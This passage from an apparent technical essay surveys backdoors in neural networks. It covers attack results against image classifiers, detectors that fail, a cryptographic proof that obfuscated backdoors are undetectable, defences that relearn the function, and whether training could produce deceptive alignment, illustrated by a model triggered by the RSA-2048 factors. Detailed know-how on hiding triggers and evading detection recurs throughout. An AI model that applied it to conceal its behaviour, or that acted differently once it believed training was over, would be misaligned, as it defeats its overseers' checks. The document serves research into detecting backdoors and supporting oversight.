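| CIFAR-10, ConvNet | 80.2 | 74.1 | 99.5 | over 99 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 86.8 | 78.3 | 93.5 | 40.3 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT | 97.5 | 97.3 | 99.6 | over 99 |
| SVHN, ConvNet | 91.1 | 85.2 | 75.5 | 71.1 |
| SVHN, ResNet-18 | 94.3 | 85.2 | 80.4 | 3.1 |
| SVHN, ViT | 96.9 | 95.5 | 95.5 | 63.6 |
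| GTSRB, ConvNet | 88.7 | 80.8 | 75.0 | 4.9 |
| GTSRB, ResNet-18 | 94.4 | 87.4 | 60.8 | 21.9 |
| GTSRB, ViT | 98.0 | 97.6 | 70.8 | 56.2 |

Part of the success is due to the pattern alone. Clean ConvNets trained on SVHN classified 28.6% of images with the pattern as the target class, though the rate for clean models was below 3% in most other combinations.

They also tried three published detectors. Neural Cleanse searches for an unusually small pattern that sends all images to one class, FeatureRE does something similar with the network's internal features, and UNICORN combines the two approaches. Their average advantages were 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, respectively. With only ten backdoored and ten clean models per combination, a detector that guessed at random could easily score 0.14, because the measure ignores the sign of the difference. UNICORN reached 0.5 in two of the nine combinations.

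Measuring accuracy would probably have worked better in several cases. On SVHN, the attack reduced ResNet-18's accuracy by nine points, while the honest model with added noise stayed at 94.3%. A detector given the expected accuracy could tell most of these models apart using ordinary test images. An undetectable backdoor can't reduce accuracy like this, so the theorem evidently does not cover these models.

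The attack's settings explain why. For ResNet-18 with ten classes, the theorem requires θ/k to be far below 0.8, but Choudhary and colleagues report values from 419 to 1,164. At these values, the backdoor term ξs is typically four to seven times as long as the noise meant to mask it. Anyone with the original weights could subtract them and find that the changes to all ten units point in nearly the same or opposite directions. Choudhary and colleagues argue that the ratio does not grow with layer size, which is compatible with the theorem's condition for very large layers but doesn't protect the models they tested.

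The honest model also has noise added to its finished weights, which ordinary developers don't do, so it raises a smaller version of the question about obfuscation. Choudhary and colleagues reply that the noise hardly affects the model's answers, so a detector that flagged noisy models would be raising false alarms. The noised models did agree with the originals on 97% to almost 100% of test images. But a bank that deals only with suppliers who add no noise could tolerate those false alarms, just as it could refuse every obfuscated model. Adding noise takes little effort, though, and an honest developer could do it without anyone objecting.

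Choudhary and colleagues tested only image classifiers. They leave open whether suitable triggers exist for language, where the attacker cannot add a faint pattern to the input. The main constructions compare as follows:

| Construction | Honest model | Access | Assumption | Effect of the trigger | Language models? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues, signature check | Any | Black-box | One-way functions | Attacker chooses the answer | Yes, if the prompt can carry a signature |
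| Goldwasser and colleagues, Fourier features | One random hidden layer | White-box | CLWE | Reverses the answer | No |
| Kalavasis and colleagues | Any, obfuscated before release | White-box | One-way functions and iO | Attacker chooses the answer, or a second language model takes over | Yes, with a steganographic function |
| Bogdanov and colleagues | Deep network with a fixed random first layer | White-box | None for hiding the backdoor; lattice problems for keeping outsiders from using it | Two distant inputs get nearly the same output | No |
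| Choudhary and colleagues | Trained image classifier with added noise | White-box | Sparse PCA | Sends the image to a chosen class | Open |

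## Recognising the trigger when it arrives

A bank that cannot tell whether its loan model contains a backdoor can still try to determine whether a particular application activates one. This is called run-time detection. It can be much easier than examining the model, because the bank now has the input that would contain the trigger.

For example, the bank can run the obfuscated loan classifier of Kalavasis and colleagues on an application twice, once with the rounding that erases triggers and once without it. If the two answers differ widely, the erased digits contained a trigger. The bank does not need to understand the obfuscated circuit to run this test.

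Searching for an unknown trigger is harder, at least in the worst case. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) considers image classifiers with a trigger patch, a small block of pixels that forces one class whatever the rest of the image shows. Deciding whether a ReLU network has such a patch involves both a search over all patches and a check over all images. This problem is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, so it is at least as hard as every problem in NP and, specialists believe, harder. A defender who has received a suspicious image can skip the search, paste parts of the image onto a hundred ordinary ones and see whether they all change class.

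### The detection game

Christiano and colleagues study run-time detection as a game about a class F of functions that answer 0 or 1 to n-bit inputs. F might be, for example, all decision trees up to a certain size. The game has four steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, chooses a distribution D of inputs and an original function f from F.
2. Chance picks the trigger x* from D.
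3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f* from F. It must give the opposite answer to f on x*, but may differ from f on at most a fraction ε of inputs from D.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a fresh random input x, or f* with x*. The defender must say which.

The defender has white-box access and can run the function on more random inputs from D. Guessing wins half the time, and the class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with probability at least 1 − δ against every attacker.

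For the bank, this means the consultancy must get a loan approved for someone picked at random from the usual applicants. Nobody alters the application, so it looks like any other. The defender has to find something wrong with the function or with how it handles this application.

If the attacker could choose the trigger, she could take any two functions that differ on a single input and call either one the original. She must also commit to f before she sees x*. Suppose F consists of functions that each approve exactly one application. If she already knew x*, she could let f approve only x* and let f* approve only some other random application. Whether given f or f*, the defender would then see a function that approves one random application, together with an unrelated random input, so no method could do better than guessing.

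The linear defence of Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues addresses a different threat. Their attacker picks the application she wants approved but has no control over the true relationship between inputs and answers, whereas in the game the attacker picks the original function and the application is random. Their defence needs only black-box access to produce an answer that is accurate on average and almost the same with or without a backdoor. To win the game, however, the defender must in effect work out exactly what f would have output.

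### A trigger that no efficient defender can recognise

Christiano and colleagues call a class efficiently defendable if a polynomial-time method works whenever ε is below some inverse polynomial in n and 1/δ. They prove in Theorem 5.5 that polynomial-size Boolean circuits are not efficiently defendable if one-way functions and iO exist. The attack changes the output on only one of the 2ⁿ inputs, so ε is as small as it can usefully be.

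The proof uses a puncturable pseudorandom function. An ordinary pseudorandom function has a secret key K, and its answers look like independent coin flips to anyone who can query it but doesn't know K. In a puncturable one, the key holder can also produce a punctured key K{x*} for any input x*. *Program Obfuscation II*, a set of lecture notes, gives two conditions for this:

- K{x*} gives the same answer as K on every input except x*.
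- Someone who holds K{x*} still cannot efficiently tell the true answer on x* from a random one.

A standard construction arranges strings in a binary tree and needs only a PRG that doubles the length of its seed. The root is the key K. Running the PRG on K gives a string whose two halves become the root's children, and the same step repeats for n levels. The bits of an input mark a path down the tree, with 0 for left and 1 for right, and the output is the first bit of the string at the end of the path.

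With n = 3, puncturing the key at 101 means replacing K with the strings at nodes 0, 11 and 100. The string at node 0 gives the answers for the four inputs that begin with 0, the string at 11 gives two more, and the string at 100 is itself the answer for that input. Together they cover seven of the eight inputs, and none of them leads to 101. PRGs can be built from one-way functions, so puncturable functions can be too.

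Let C_K be a circuit that computes such a function with a one-bit answer. The attacker makes D uniform, picks K at random and sets f = iO(C_K). Once she learns x*, she writes a second circuit that

- uses K{x*} to answer every input other than x*;
- returns a stored bit, 1 − C_K(x*), on x*.

Obfuscating this circuit gives f*. To compare it with f, the proof introduces a function f̃, which the attacker builds in the same way except that the stored bit is the correct one, C_K(x*). The chain is then

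(f, x) ≡ (f, x*) ≈ (f̃, x*) ≈ (f*, x*),

where ≡ means that the two pairs have identical distributions and ≈ that no efficient algorithm can tell them apart.

Replacing x with x* makes no difference, because both are random inputs independent of f. This requires no cryptographic assumption, only that the attacker commits to f before the trigger is chosen at random.

Replacing f with f̃ relies on iO. The punctured key is correct everywhere except on x*, where the stored bit gives the correct value, so the two underlying circuits behave identically. When the circuits are also the same size, iO makes their obfuscated versions indistinguishable. This holds even though the defender knows x*, which is written into only one of the circuits, because iO protects even against someone who has both original circuits in full.

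Replacing f̃ with f* flips the stored bit. This step of the proof relies on the puncturable function, and therefore on one-way functions. If a defender could notice the flip, someone who held x*, K{x*} and a bit b, but not K, could build the circuit with b as its stored bit, obfuscate it and give it to that defender. The defender's verdict would then help them tell whether b was the true answer on x*, which the second condition rules out.

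An efficient defender who holds the trigger and the full description of the function can therefore do only negligibly better than guessing. Someone who also had the original key K would easily succeed by computing C_K(x*) and comparing it with the function's answer.

In the tree construction, a punctured key reveals x* because x* is the only input its strings don't cover. Obfuscation hides this. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a companion post to Christiano and colleagues' work at the Alignment Research Center, mentions that a puncturable function whose keys hide the missing input might be enough without iO.

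The original function in this proof approves half of all applications for no discernible reason, so no bank would buy it. The proof requires such a function because if the answers on other inputs gave any clue to the right answer on x*, the defender could use that clue to spot the change.

### When relearning the function is enough

Most useful functions are more predictable, and the Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension of a class measures how predictable it is. Suppose a bank approves everyone whose income exceeds some threshold. The bank can approve or reject any single applicant by changing the threshold, but no threshold approves the poorer of two applicants and rejects the richer. The class of threshold rules therefore has VC dimension 1. In general, the VC dimension is the size d of the largest set of inputs for which the class contains a function giving each of the 2ᵈ possible combinations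 of yes-or-no answers. For neural networks, according to ARC, it is similar to the number of parameters.

A defender with unlimited computing time can succeed with high confidence exactly when ε is small compared with 1/d. Christiano and colleagues prove that the best achievable confidence lies between 1 − 15dε and 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, with either bound replaced by 1/2 if it falls below 1/2. With d = 1,000 and ε = one in a million, the best possible defender wins between 98.5% and 99.95% of the time.

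The defender's method is to relearn the function and take a vote:

1. Draw a batch of about 1/(5ε) random inputs and label them with the suspect function.
2. From these examples alone, predict the answer on the input under suspicion.
3. Repeat with fresh batches, and reject the input if most predictions disagree with the suspect function.

If the suspect function is f*, a batch of this size has at most a one-in-five chance of including an input on which f and f* differ. A batch without such an input contains only answers that f would also have given, so it leads to a prediction of f(x*) rather than f*(x*). Voting across batches removes the effect of the occasional bad one. Larger batches would make each prediction more accurate, but they would also be more likely to include a corrupted answer.

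The trigger's randomness also matters here, because even a good learner is wrong on some inputs, and an attacker who could choose x* would choose one of those.

The upper limit on confidence comes from an attacker who uses d inputs on which the class allows every combination of answers. She chooses each answer by a fair coin flip, then reverses the answer on the trigger. The answers are just as random after the reversal as before, so the defender learns nothing from them.

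The prediction method in the proof takes exponential time. Christiano and colleagues also analyse an alternative that needs only one draw. The defender draws a random function h and rejects the input if h and the suspect function give different answers on it. The probability of drawing a given h falls exponentially with the number of inputs on which it disagrees with the suspect function. Since f and f* are so similar, the distribution of h is nearly the same whichever of them the defender has. The guarantee is weaker by a logarithmic factor. They hope for an efficient approximation, such as adding random noise to a network's parameters instead of retraining it.

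The original method can be made efficient for some classes. A class is efficiently learnable, in the probably approximately correct (PAC) sense, if a polynomial-time algorithm can find a good approximation to any function in it from random labelled examples. The algorithm must work for any input distribution and reach any error rate and confidence the user chooses. Every efficiently learnable class is also efficiently defendable, because the learning algorithm can replace the slow prediction method. The proof uses 922 votes to keep the chance of failure below 1%.

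The converse fails, because a class of functions can be defendable without being efficiently learnable. Christiano and colleagues show this with a class of 2ⁿ random functions. Almost certainly, every two disagree on about half of all inputs, so the attacker has no f* close enough to f, and a defender who accepts everything wins. But no efficient algorithm can learn a random function. Random functions have no short description, so in the proof all algorithms have access to a shared random table. Christiano and colleagues conjecture that a class of pseudorandom functions would also work.

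The attacker gets a valid f* if the class also contains copies of these pseudorandom functions with one answer changed. If each copy's description shows which input has the changed answer, the defender can find that input by reading it. Theorem 5.5 also changes one answer of a pseudorandom function, but its class is large enough to include obfuscated programs, so the attacker can hide which input is affected, and this makes defence impossible.

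### Checking the depth of a leaf

Christiano and colleagues also found a defence that requires no relearning. A decision tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input, each chosen according to the earlier results, and ends at a leaf marked 0 or 1. If inputs are uniformly random, a leaf reached after k different tests receives a fraction 2⁻ᵏ of them, so a tree needs many tests to single out a rare input.

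The defender therefore counts the questions, k, that an input answers on the way to its leaf, and rejects the input if 2⁻ᵏ ≤ δ/s, where s is the number of leaves in the tree. With 1,000 leaves and δ = 1%, the cutoff is one in 100,000, so the defender rejects any input that takes 17 or more questions.

Honest inputs are rarely rejected. At most s leaves lie beyond the cutoff, and each receives at most a fraction δ/s of all inputs, so together they receive at most a fraction δ.

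The trigger x* was a random input for the original tree, so with 99% probability it reaches a leaf there that receives more than one in 100,000 inputs. The two trees give opposite answers on every input that shares a leaf with x* in both trees, so these inputs make up at most a fraction ε of all inputs. Under uniform inputs, they also make up at least the product of the two leaves' fractions. If ε is below one in ten billion, x*'s leaf in the backdoored tree must therefore receive fewer than one in 100,000 inputs, and the defender rejects x*.

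This check takes no longer than running the tree once. Learning a tree takes many examples, and Christiano and colleagues know of no proof that polynomial-size trees can be learned efficiently from random examples alone, even with uniform inputs. They call this kind of defence mechanistic because it examines how the function computes its answer.

The obvious extension to Boolean formulas is to reject an input if some gate receives a combination of bits that it rarely receives. An example by Thomas Read shows how an attacker can avoid this. The original formula is "xₙ and xₙ₋₁". The backdoored one also returns 1 when x₁ to xₙ₋₁ are all 1, which changes the answer only on the input 11…10. Written in the direct way, the backdoored formula has a part that is true for one input in 2ⁿ⁻¹, so the check would reject the trigger. But Read found an equivalent formula in which every gate receives every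 combination of bits for at least one input in eight. A defender would have to rewrite the formula before checking it.

### The networks that training reaches

A method that defends a class also defends every smaller class inside it, because the attacker has fewer functions to choose from. Impossibility results carry over only to larger classes. Neural networks can compute anything that circuits can, so Theorem 5.5 applies to the class of all polynomial-size networks. It does not apply to the much smaller class of networks that people obtain by training.

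ARC thinks ordinary training is rather unlikely to produce anything as precise as an obfuscated punctured function. It considers it much more plausible that trained networks are obfuscated informally, since researchers still struggle to work out how they compute their answers. The theorem gives no guarantee for that kind of obfuscation, in either direction. Christiano and colleagues are interested in the question partly because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well only when it sees signs that it is in training.

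Trained networks may also be easier to defend because their functions were learned from examples. An efficient training procedure produced the honest loan model, so the bank may be able to repeat that procedure with the suspect model's answers as labels. This defence requires only that the original function be learnable. It does not involve inspecting the backdoored model's internals, so obfuscating them does not defeat it.

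However, the guarantees hold only under strict conditions. For a loan classifier with 10,000 weights and an assumed VC dimension of 10,000, a 1% failure rate requires about three million applications in every batch, and the backdoor must affect fewer than one application in 15 million. ARC points out that such bounds are notoriously pessimistic for neural networks, and that the defence works better whenever learning works better than theory predicts. But two networks trained for the same task usually disagree on some ordinary inputs. If the retrained models disagreed with the original on 3% of applications, the bank would reject 3% of its honest customers. A consultancy that can choose whose loan to approve may also look for an applicant whom retrained models tend to misjudge.

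Attempts to detect anomalies from a model's internals have had mixed results. In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) found detectors that worked well on some tasks, but none that worked across all models and tasks. They think the methods could be useful where little is at stake. In a later post, an ARC researcher writes that this line of work is "mostly on the back burner" there. He accepts that analysing finished weights would be hopeless in the worst case if someone had obfuscated them, and describes a plan to monitor training instead.

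Christiano and colleagues leave open whether, under reasonable hardness assumptions, polynomial-size circuits of logarithmic depth are efficiently defendable. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, and here it grows in proportion to log n. These circuits are not efficiently learnable if computing cube roots modulo a product of two unknown primes is hard. That doesn't settle whether they are defendable, because a defender can read the circuit while a learner sees only examples.

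The proof of Theorem 5.5 does not settle this case. Its tree construction runs the generator n times in succession, which makes the circuit too deep, and the obfuscated program would also have to be shallow. The answer matters for neural networks because a circuit can add n numbers in logarithmic depth, so a network with a fixed number of layers is a shallow circuit in this sense. An efficient defence for shallow circuits would therefore also work for such networks.

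## Whether training could produce such a backdoor

An attacker designed every backdoor described so far. She chose the condition, wrote it into the network and kept the key. Suppose instead that the consultancy is honest, trains the bank's model in the usual way and tampers with nothing. The finished network might still contain a condition that no efficient search can find, but the built examples don't show this by themselves. An argument from them to ordinary networks needs four premises:

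1. The architecture can express such a backdoor.
2. Training can reach weights that contain one.
3. Something in training favours those weights over equally accurate weights without a backdoor.
4. The trigger will occur, although nobody holds a key.

The constructions are good evidence only for the first premise. The other premises hold in the attack because the attacker writes the weights directly, has a motive and makes the triggers.

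Some terms also have to change. Undetectability is defined by comparing backdoored models with honest ones, but a network produced by the agreed training procedure is honest by definition, whatever it contains. Unelicitability carries over more easily. Without a key, it means that nobody can efficiently find an activating input.

### Room in the network

*Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (Abbe and Sandon, 2020) cites the standard result that if a program computes a yes-or-no function in T steps, a neural network of size at most proportional to T² can compute it too. Any efficient check therefore fits into a network of polynomial size.

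Such a backdoor would also fit in a model of realistic size. Suppose it activates when the input contains two 1,024-bit numbers whose product equals a stored 2,048-bit number. Schoolbook multiplication of numbers this long takes about six million gates, and a model with seven billion weights has over a thousand weights per gate. The check doesn't need many layers, because a network unit can add many bits at once.

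Hiding the check takes far more parameters than running it, and an obfuscated circuit for a language model would be too large to store, let alone train. An ordinary architecture can therefore easily express a backdoor that nobody can activate without a secret, but not one that is provably undetectable. A backdoor in a trained network may stay hidden without such a proof, because researchers cannot yet interpret most of what the weights compute.

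### What the loss leaves alone

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the model's errors on the training data. A large language model trains on something like 10¹³ tokens and makes a prediction at each one, which gives 10¹³ inputs. If a condition holds on a random input with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, the expected number of times it fires during the whole of training is

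10¹³ × 3 × 10⁻³⁹ = 3 × 10⁻²⁶.

The chance that it fires even once is no larger than this. A network with the backdoor and an otherwise identical one without it therefore get the same loss on every example, and the loss neither rewards nor punishes the backdoor. (Real text isn't random, so the calculation assumes that the solution to the condition doesn't happen to be in the training data.)

A planted signature check produces no training signal, so further training does not remove it. But this lack of signal also means that training does not push the model to build a check in the first place. If six million gates must be wired correctly before the circuit does anything, and no partly built version improves any prediction, the circuit could form only by chance.

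The parts of such a backdoor might still have other uses. A model that learns arithmetic may build some of the machinery for multiplication, and a model trained on web pages may memorise a famous number. But the loss never trains the model to connect recognising the solution with behaving badly.

A gradual route through weaker conditions runs into a different obstacle. A condition that tests only ten bits holds on one input in 1,024, so it fires about ten billion times in 10¹³ inputs. If the behaviour it sets off is bad, the loss punishes it each time. Gradient descent may respond by removing the behaviour or by narrowing the condition, and narrowing is the worrying case:

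| Bits tested | Expected firings in 10¹³ inputs |
|---|---|
| 10 | 10 billion |
| 20 | 10 million |
| 30 | 9,300 |
| 40 | 9 |
| 44 | 0.6 |
| 128 | 3 × 10⁻²⁶ |

The pressure to narrow the condition fades at around 44 bits, because narrowing it further would not reduce the loss. This is far short of cryptographic strength. A tester who could recognise a triggered input would need about 10¹³ random attempts to find one, roughly the number of inputs used in training, and anyone with the weights might find a faster way. The loss alone can explain why a trained network would misbehave too rarely for its training data to show it, but not why the misbehaviour would be as hard to find as a cipher is to break.

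Weight decay erodes unused circuitry. Many training programs shrink every weight by a small factor at each step, so a weight that no gradient restores shrinks toward zero. With a learning rate of 10⁻⁴ and a decay setting of 0.1, both ordinary values, each weight loses one part in 100,000 per step. After 100,000 steps, an unused weight is down to 37% of its original size. A signal passing through ten layers of such weights falls to 0.37¹⁰, or about 0.00005, of its original strength, too weak to override the model's answer.

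The calculation simplifies real training. Normalisation steps in transformers rescale signals and can undo part of the shrinkage, and programmers often reduce the learning rate towards the end of training, which slows the decay. The main exception to this decay is a check that shares its weights with a useful computation. If the model needs a multiplier for arithmetic, gradient descent maintains it, so only the few weights that connect it to the bad behaviour are left to decay.

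Unused circuitry also takes up capacity that the network could otherwise use to lower its loss. Six million gates would take up little of a network with seven billion weights, perhaps a tenth of a per cent at one weight per gate. The lost capacity would be a much stronger reason to doubt that training could produce an obfuscated backdoor, which would take up most of any network that contained it.

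### Training that can learn anything

A theorem by Abbe and Sandon seems to settle whether training can reach such a backdoor. It concerns stochastic gradient descent (SGD) that updates the weights after every example. If an efficient algorithm can learn a class of functions to accuracy α from a polynomial number of labelled examples, then SGD can train some network of polynomial size, from particular starting weights, to accuracy α − o(1) in a polynomial number of steps. The o(1) term shrinks to zero as the inputs get longer. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) had already claimed this for specially constructed networks.

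Parity functions show why this is surprising. Each input is a string of n bits, and the label records whether the number of ones in some secret subset of positions is odd or even. An algebraic method can treat each example as a linear equation and solve for the subset after slightly more than n examples. The task is normally very hard for gradient descent, because a guess that has most of the subset right is still no more accurate than a coin toss. However, SGD also learns parities when it starts from the right weights.

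The proof uses starting weights that make the network emulate the other learning algorithm, with some of the connections serving as memory. Each example causes a gradient update, and the network is arranged so that this update writes to the memory what the emulated algorithm would have written. The result still holds with a little noise in every weight at every step.

The starting weights don't depend on which function the network has to learn. Abbe and Sandon add that a single starting network can cover every learning problem that some algorithm solves within a fixed polynomial budget of examples and time. One of the algorithms that such a network could run would presumably learn the honest loan model and then add a secret check. SGD on honest data would then produce a backdoored network. An accuracy guarantee wouldn't rule this out, because a check that passes with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ has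 no visible effect on accuracy.

However, someone has to design such starting weights, just as someone has to design a planted signature check, so the design work has only moved from the end of training to the beginning. Engineers start from random weights, and the theorem gives no reason to think that those contain a working computer. Abbe and Sandon treat learning from chosen starting weights and learning from random ones as separate questions, and their theorem concerns the first. They claim only that it shows no general proof of deep learning's limits is possible without further constraints. The fact that SGD produced a network is therefore not enough to rule out a hidden backdoor.

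The same paper shows how much depends on the details. If each step averages the gradient over a large batch of m examples and adds a little random noise, the accuracy is at most

1/2 + (J/σ) · (1/m + C)^(1/4).

Here σ is the size of the noise, and J measures how far the weights would move if the labels were random. C is the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn from the class. Two different parity functions agree on exactly half of all inputs, so C is 2⁻ⁿ. With large enough batches, the second term becomes tiny and the network does no better than guessing, whatever its starting weights. Averaging mixes together the details of single examples that the emulation depends on.

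This makes the second premise look doubtful for real training, which uses batches. But the bound is weak at practical sizes. With a million examples per batch, the last factor is about 0.03, so the bound rules out nothing once J/σ exceeds 16. It also applies to functions that output "yes" on about half of inputs, whereas a backdoor's condition is false on almost all of them. For random starting weights and SGD without added noise, Abbe and Sandon only conjecture that training fails when the target function has almost no correlation with what a random network computes.

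A network can't learn someone else's secret check by imitation if that check is a pseudorandom function. By definition, no efficient algorithm can learn a secret pseudorandom function from examples of its answers, and a training run is an efficient algorithm. The definition doesn't rule out a training run producing a different pseudorandom function, but nothing in the examples would guide it toward one.

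### Hard-to-find inputs that nobody planted

Cryptographic hardness can arise without a designer. The evidence is a theorem by Bogdanov and colleagues, who planted a secret vector in the fixed random first layer of a deep network. The theorem also has a consequence for networks that nobody has tampered with.

Backdoored and clean networks of this class have nearly the same distribution, so a property that almost all backdoored networks have must also be common among clean ones. Every backdoored network contains collisions, which are pairs of different inputs with almost identical outputs. No efficient algorithm can find these collisions without the secret vector. Most clean networks must therefore contain such collisions too, and because clean networks have no secret vector, nobody can find them efficiently.

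A rough count leads to the same conclusion. For a first layer that compresses n = 10,000 numbers to m = 400, there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰¹⁰, candidate vectors whose entries are all +1 or −1. If each row's output must be within 2√n · 2^(−n/m) of zero, a given vector meets the condition for one row with probability about 1.6 × 2⁻²⁵, and for all 400 rows with probability about 1.6⁴⁰⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. A random layer with no planted backdoor therefore maps about 10⁸¹ of these vectors to nearly zero on average. Each is a potential secret vector, but they make up only one in 10²⁹²⁹ of the candidates, and finding one would mean solving a lattice problem that cryptographers believe to be hard.

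Bogdanov and colleagues take this result to mean that natural networks have cryptographic properties of their own. The result refutes the claim that inputs this hard to find exist only where someone put them, but it is much weaker evidence about what training does.

The frozen first layer makes the collisions hard to find, so they would be just as hard to find if the rest of the network had learned nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues suspect that other kinds of random compression would behave similarly, but leave this open. Unlike this frozen layer, a language model's first layer changes throughout training.

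A collision, which makes the network treat two different inputs alike, is also much less than a backdoor that would worry the bank. Such a backdoor contains a second behaviour that the network switches to, and nobody has shown that hard-to-find switches arise in the same way as collisions.

The same paper gives a reason to doubt that they do. Nearly all cryptographic functions are carefully designed, and small changes to their implementation can destroy their security. Almost all known systems rely on exact arithmetic in rigid mathematical structures, which Bogdanov and colleagues say neural networks and other models that learn from noisy data can't easily express. The conversion from circuits shows that neural networks can express this arithmetic in principle, but gradient descent works by making many small changes, so it is poorly suited to finding a design that a small change can break.

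For example, simple counting was enough to reveal the secret of the satisfiability design described earlier. A backdoor that arose by accident would have to avoid every such flaw without anyone checking for them. Training also wouldn't push the model to avoid them, because the loss doesn't measure how hard a trigger is to find.

### A reason for training to favour it

Even if training can reach a backdoored network, it can also reach a vast number of equally accurate networks without a backdoor. An attacker deliberately chooses the backdoored one. Without an attacker, something else has to steer training toward it, and the best-known candidate is deceptive alignment.

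The term "deceptive alignment" comes from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019), which analyses trained models that are themselves optimisers, meaning they search for ways to achieve some objective. That objective may differ from the one their developers trained them for. A model is deceptively aligned if it works out what its developers want and does it during training, but would behave differently if it saw clues that training was over.

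*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* summarises why this might happen. A model could learn about the training objective from its inputs before gradient descent has made it pursue that objective. It would then have a reason to appear aligned, so that it could get through training without further changes to its goals. Its good behaviour would give it the same low loss as a model that actually shared the developers' aims.

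This would weaken the argument from weight decay considerably. A deceptively aligned model would use its general ability to reason and plan to judge whether it was still in training, and gradient descent would maintain that ability because every task uses it. The model wouldn't need a separate checking circuit that sits idle throughout training. One of ARC's main worries is that pressures towards simpler networks might even favour deceptive models, because goal-directed reasoning is a deeper and more general strategy than the alternatives.

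A model that pursues the developers' objective directly has advantages over a deceptive one, because it can skip the extra reasoning and can't give itself away by mistake. If a deceptive model wrongly concluded that training was over on one input in a million, it would misbehave about ten million times in 10¹³ inputs, and training would penalize it each time. A deceptive model that lasted through training would therefore have to be very cautious, which is some reason to expect it to have a strict trigger. This argument doesn't show how often such models arise.

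Christiano and colleagues treat deceptive alignment as a special kind of backdoor so that they can apply their detection game to it:

| In the detection game | In the analogy |
|---|---|
| Input distribution D | The training distribution |
| Original function f | A fully cooperative model |
| Backdoored function f* | A deceptively aligned model |
| Trigger x* | An input on which that model stops cooperating |

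The game's assumption that the trigger is rare fits real training well. A defender with unlimited computing time can win the game if the fraction ε of inputs on which f and f* differ is small compared with one over the VC dimension. A neural network's VC dimension is roughly its number of parameters, and developers tend to increase the training data in proportion to that number. If a model with 5 × 10¹¹ parameters trained on 10¹³ inputs and ε were as large as one in ten billion, the bad behaviour would appear about 1,000 times during training, and gradient descent would probably remove it. ARC concludes that any bad behaviour that survives training is rare enough for a defence to exist, at least in the game.

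The defence carries over badly to deceptively aligned models because it relies on a random trigger, whereas such a model would use its own reasoning to choose when to stop cooperating. Christiano and colleagues point out that a defence based on relearning may only exploit this difference between backdoors and deceptive alignment. If learning produced the deceptive model, relearning could well produce another.

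The attacker in the game can also choose f* from the whole class, whereas ordinary training produces functions from a much narrower range that nobody has described precisely. ARC sees a dilemma in this, because an unrestricted attacker always wins, but any particular restriction may not match what training does. The game also requires a cooperative original, f, which a developer may never have had. She would then have no clean model to restore, and "what f would have answered" would have to mean the answer she wanted.

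A developer checking its own model for a backdoor has an advantage over a bank that buys a finished one, because the developer has the training data and can save copies of the network during training. In Christiano and colleagues' impossibility proof for obfuscated circuits, the original key would reveal the trigger. They suggest that knowing how a model was produced might similarly make up for being unable to read it, and they propose versions of the game that give the defender this information. For example, if a strict trigger condition developed from looser ones, an earlier copy of the network would misbehave more often, and testers might notice. Earlier copies might not show this pattern if the model reached its condition by reasoning.

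They have more hope for defences that examine how a model computes its answer. A deceptively aligned model would need some mechanism for detecting that training was over, which would be active on the trigger and inactive on most other inputs. A monitor that recognised this mechanism wouldn't depend on the trigger being random. But they have few examples of such defences, and the leaf-depth check applies to decision trees, which are much simpler than language models.

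Experiments with deliberately trained backdoors, which the next section covers, provide some evidence about whether training preserves conditional bad behaviour once it exists, but less about whether training would create it.

### A trigger that nobody has to make

If a backdoor's trigger is cryptographically rare, the training loss won't remove the backdoor, but the backdoor will almost certainly never fire by chance either. If users sent a model 10¹⁵ inputs a day for a thousand years, a condition that holds with probability 2⁻¹²⁸ per input would have only about a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of ever firing. An attacker who holds the key can write the trigger into an input whenever she likes, but if nobody holds the key, the backdoor is harmless.

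A dangerous backdoor therefore needs a condition that is practically impossible during training and likely afterwards, such as an ordinary future date. A model that starts misbehaving in 2031 would behave normally on data collected before then. But testers can easily meet such a condition by typing "2031" into a prompt and writing matching news stories, unless the model can tell a staged future from a real one.

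Paul Christiano, who helped devise the detection game, gave the example of a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048 and behaves badly from then on. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number, published as a challenge, that is the product of two large primes. The model can check the factors with one multiplication, so false ones won't fool it. The testers can't factor a number this large, and neither can any program they train to search for bad inputs, so they couldn't write the input that triggers the bad behaviour even if they understood the model perfectly.

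The example supports the premise that the trigger will occur even though nobody holds a key. Computers and factoring methods improve, so somebody will probably factor the number eventually and publish the result, which would trigger every model that receives the news as input. Until then, the backdoor is also unelicitable, for much the same reason as the signature backdoor. It doesn't support the premises about training, because Christiano assumes that a model works this way and offers the example as a simple illustration of how a search for bad inputs could fail.

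Such a condition is less secure than it looks if testers can read and edit the network. A tester who finds the comparison with RSA-2048 can change its result from "no" to "yes" and watch what the model does. This test can produce false alarms, because a harmless model might contain a part that predicts how a hostile opponent would behave, and a careless edit could connect that part to the output. If the condition is spread across the weights, or is a conclusion the model reaches by reasoning, there may be no single comparison to change.

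Testers could also search for a description of inputs instead of a concrete input. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* discusses a proposal by Christiano in which the searching program supplies a pseudo-input, which describes a set of possible inputs. For example, a pseudo-input could be "a message that contains the factors of RSA-2048", even though nobody can write that message. An overseer judges how likely the model would be to behave unacceptably on an input that fits the description, and the developers train the model to reduce that likelihood. The overseer can't run the model on an input that doesn't exist yet, so she has to examine the model's internal workings, and the method works only as well as people can understand those workings.

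Estimating the overall probability of bad behaviour doesn't avoid this difficulty. If testers draw inputs from any distribution they can write down, the correct factors will have an astronomically small probability, so even a perfect estimate would be tiny. Training a model to reduce a probability like 10⁻³⁰⁰ would have no noticeable effect on its weights. The estimate is useful only if testers already suspect which event matters and ask what the model would do if it happened.

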